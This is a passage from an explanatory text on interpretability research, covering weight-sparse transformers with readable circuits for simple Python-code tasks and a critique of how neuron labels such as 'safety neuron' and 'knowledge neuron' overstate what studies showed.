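All these methods try to describe networks that were not designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models at OpenAI in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

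The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when the rest of the model's activations were held at their averages. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

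The circuit for quotation marks has two neurons in the first MLP block. One is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and the other is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Someone who looked only at the second neuron's highest activations would label it "double quotation marks" and miss half of its function.

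Correctly predicting a model's errors on new kinds of input is better evidence for a description than a high correlation. In one model, a circuit for nested lists determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both predictions were correct, and the first error also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

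Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, for both training and use. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Wider models improved this trade-off, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

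Even these models aren't fully readable. Some parts still respond to several things, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

To learn about existing models, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect. This approach could eventually provide readable accounts of narrow behaviours such as refusal, but so far it has worked only on small models and simple code.

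### What names like "safety neuron" mean

Researchers often name neurons after the behaviour they were studying. The names sound like descriptions of what the neurons do, but most of them record only how a study selected the neurons:

| Name | How the study selected the neurons | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neuron | High attribution for the answer to a factual prompt | The same search on grammar found neurons that follow word patterns |
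| H-Neuron | Positive weight in a probe for false answers | Suppression changed accuracy little more than suppressing random neurons |
| Safety neuron, in Llama 2 | Large change in activation after safety training | About 15,000 of the top-ranked neurons also rank highly for helpfulness |
| Safety neuron, in vision-language models | Patching it makes the usual refusal phrases less likely | In Gemma, most of the affected replies were probably still refusals |
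| Entropy neuron | Long value vector with little direct effect on particular tokens | It changes confidence through the final normalisation |

The label "entropy neuron" comes closest to being a description, because Stolfo and colleagues showed how these neurons change the spread of the output probabilities. But it doesn't cover when the neurons are active or whether they improve calibration.

"Safety neuron" is a much less precise term. The two studies use it for different things, and neither shows that the neurons detect danger. In Llama 2, the neurons shared between safety and helpfulness could just as well be called "helpfulness neurons", since the same kind of test selected them for both. If such a neuron also responds to unrelated text, the name describes only one of its functions. A developer might monitor or freeze these neurons because of the name, even though random neurons predicted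 harmful replies almost as well and other neurons might produce the same refusals.

"Neurons changed by safety training" would be a more accurate name than "safety neurons", though a clumsier one. To justify the shorter name, a study would need to say what the neuron responds to, such as requests for help with violence, and check this at both weak and strong activations on many kinds of text, including crime novels and news reports. It would also need to show that changing the neuron within its normal range affects refusals of those requests, whatever words the model uses to refuse, without changing its other answers.
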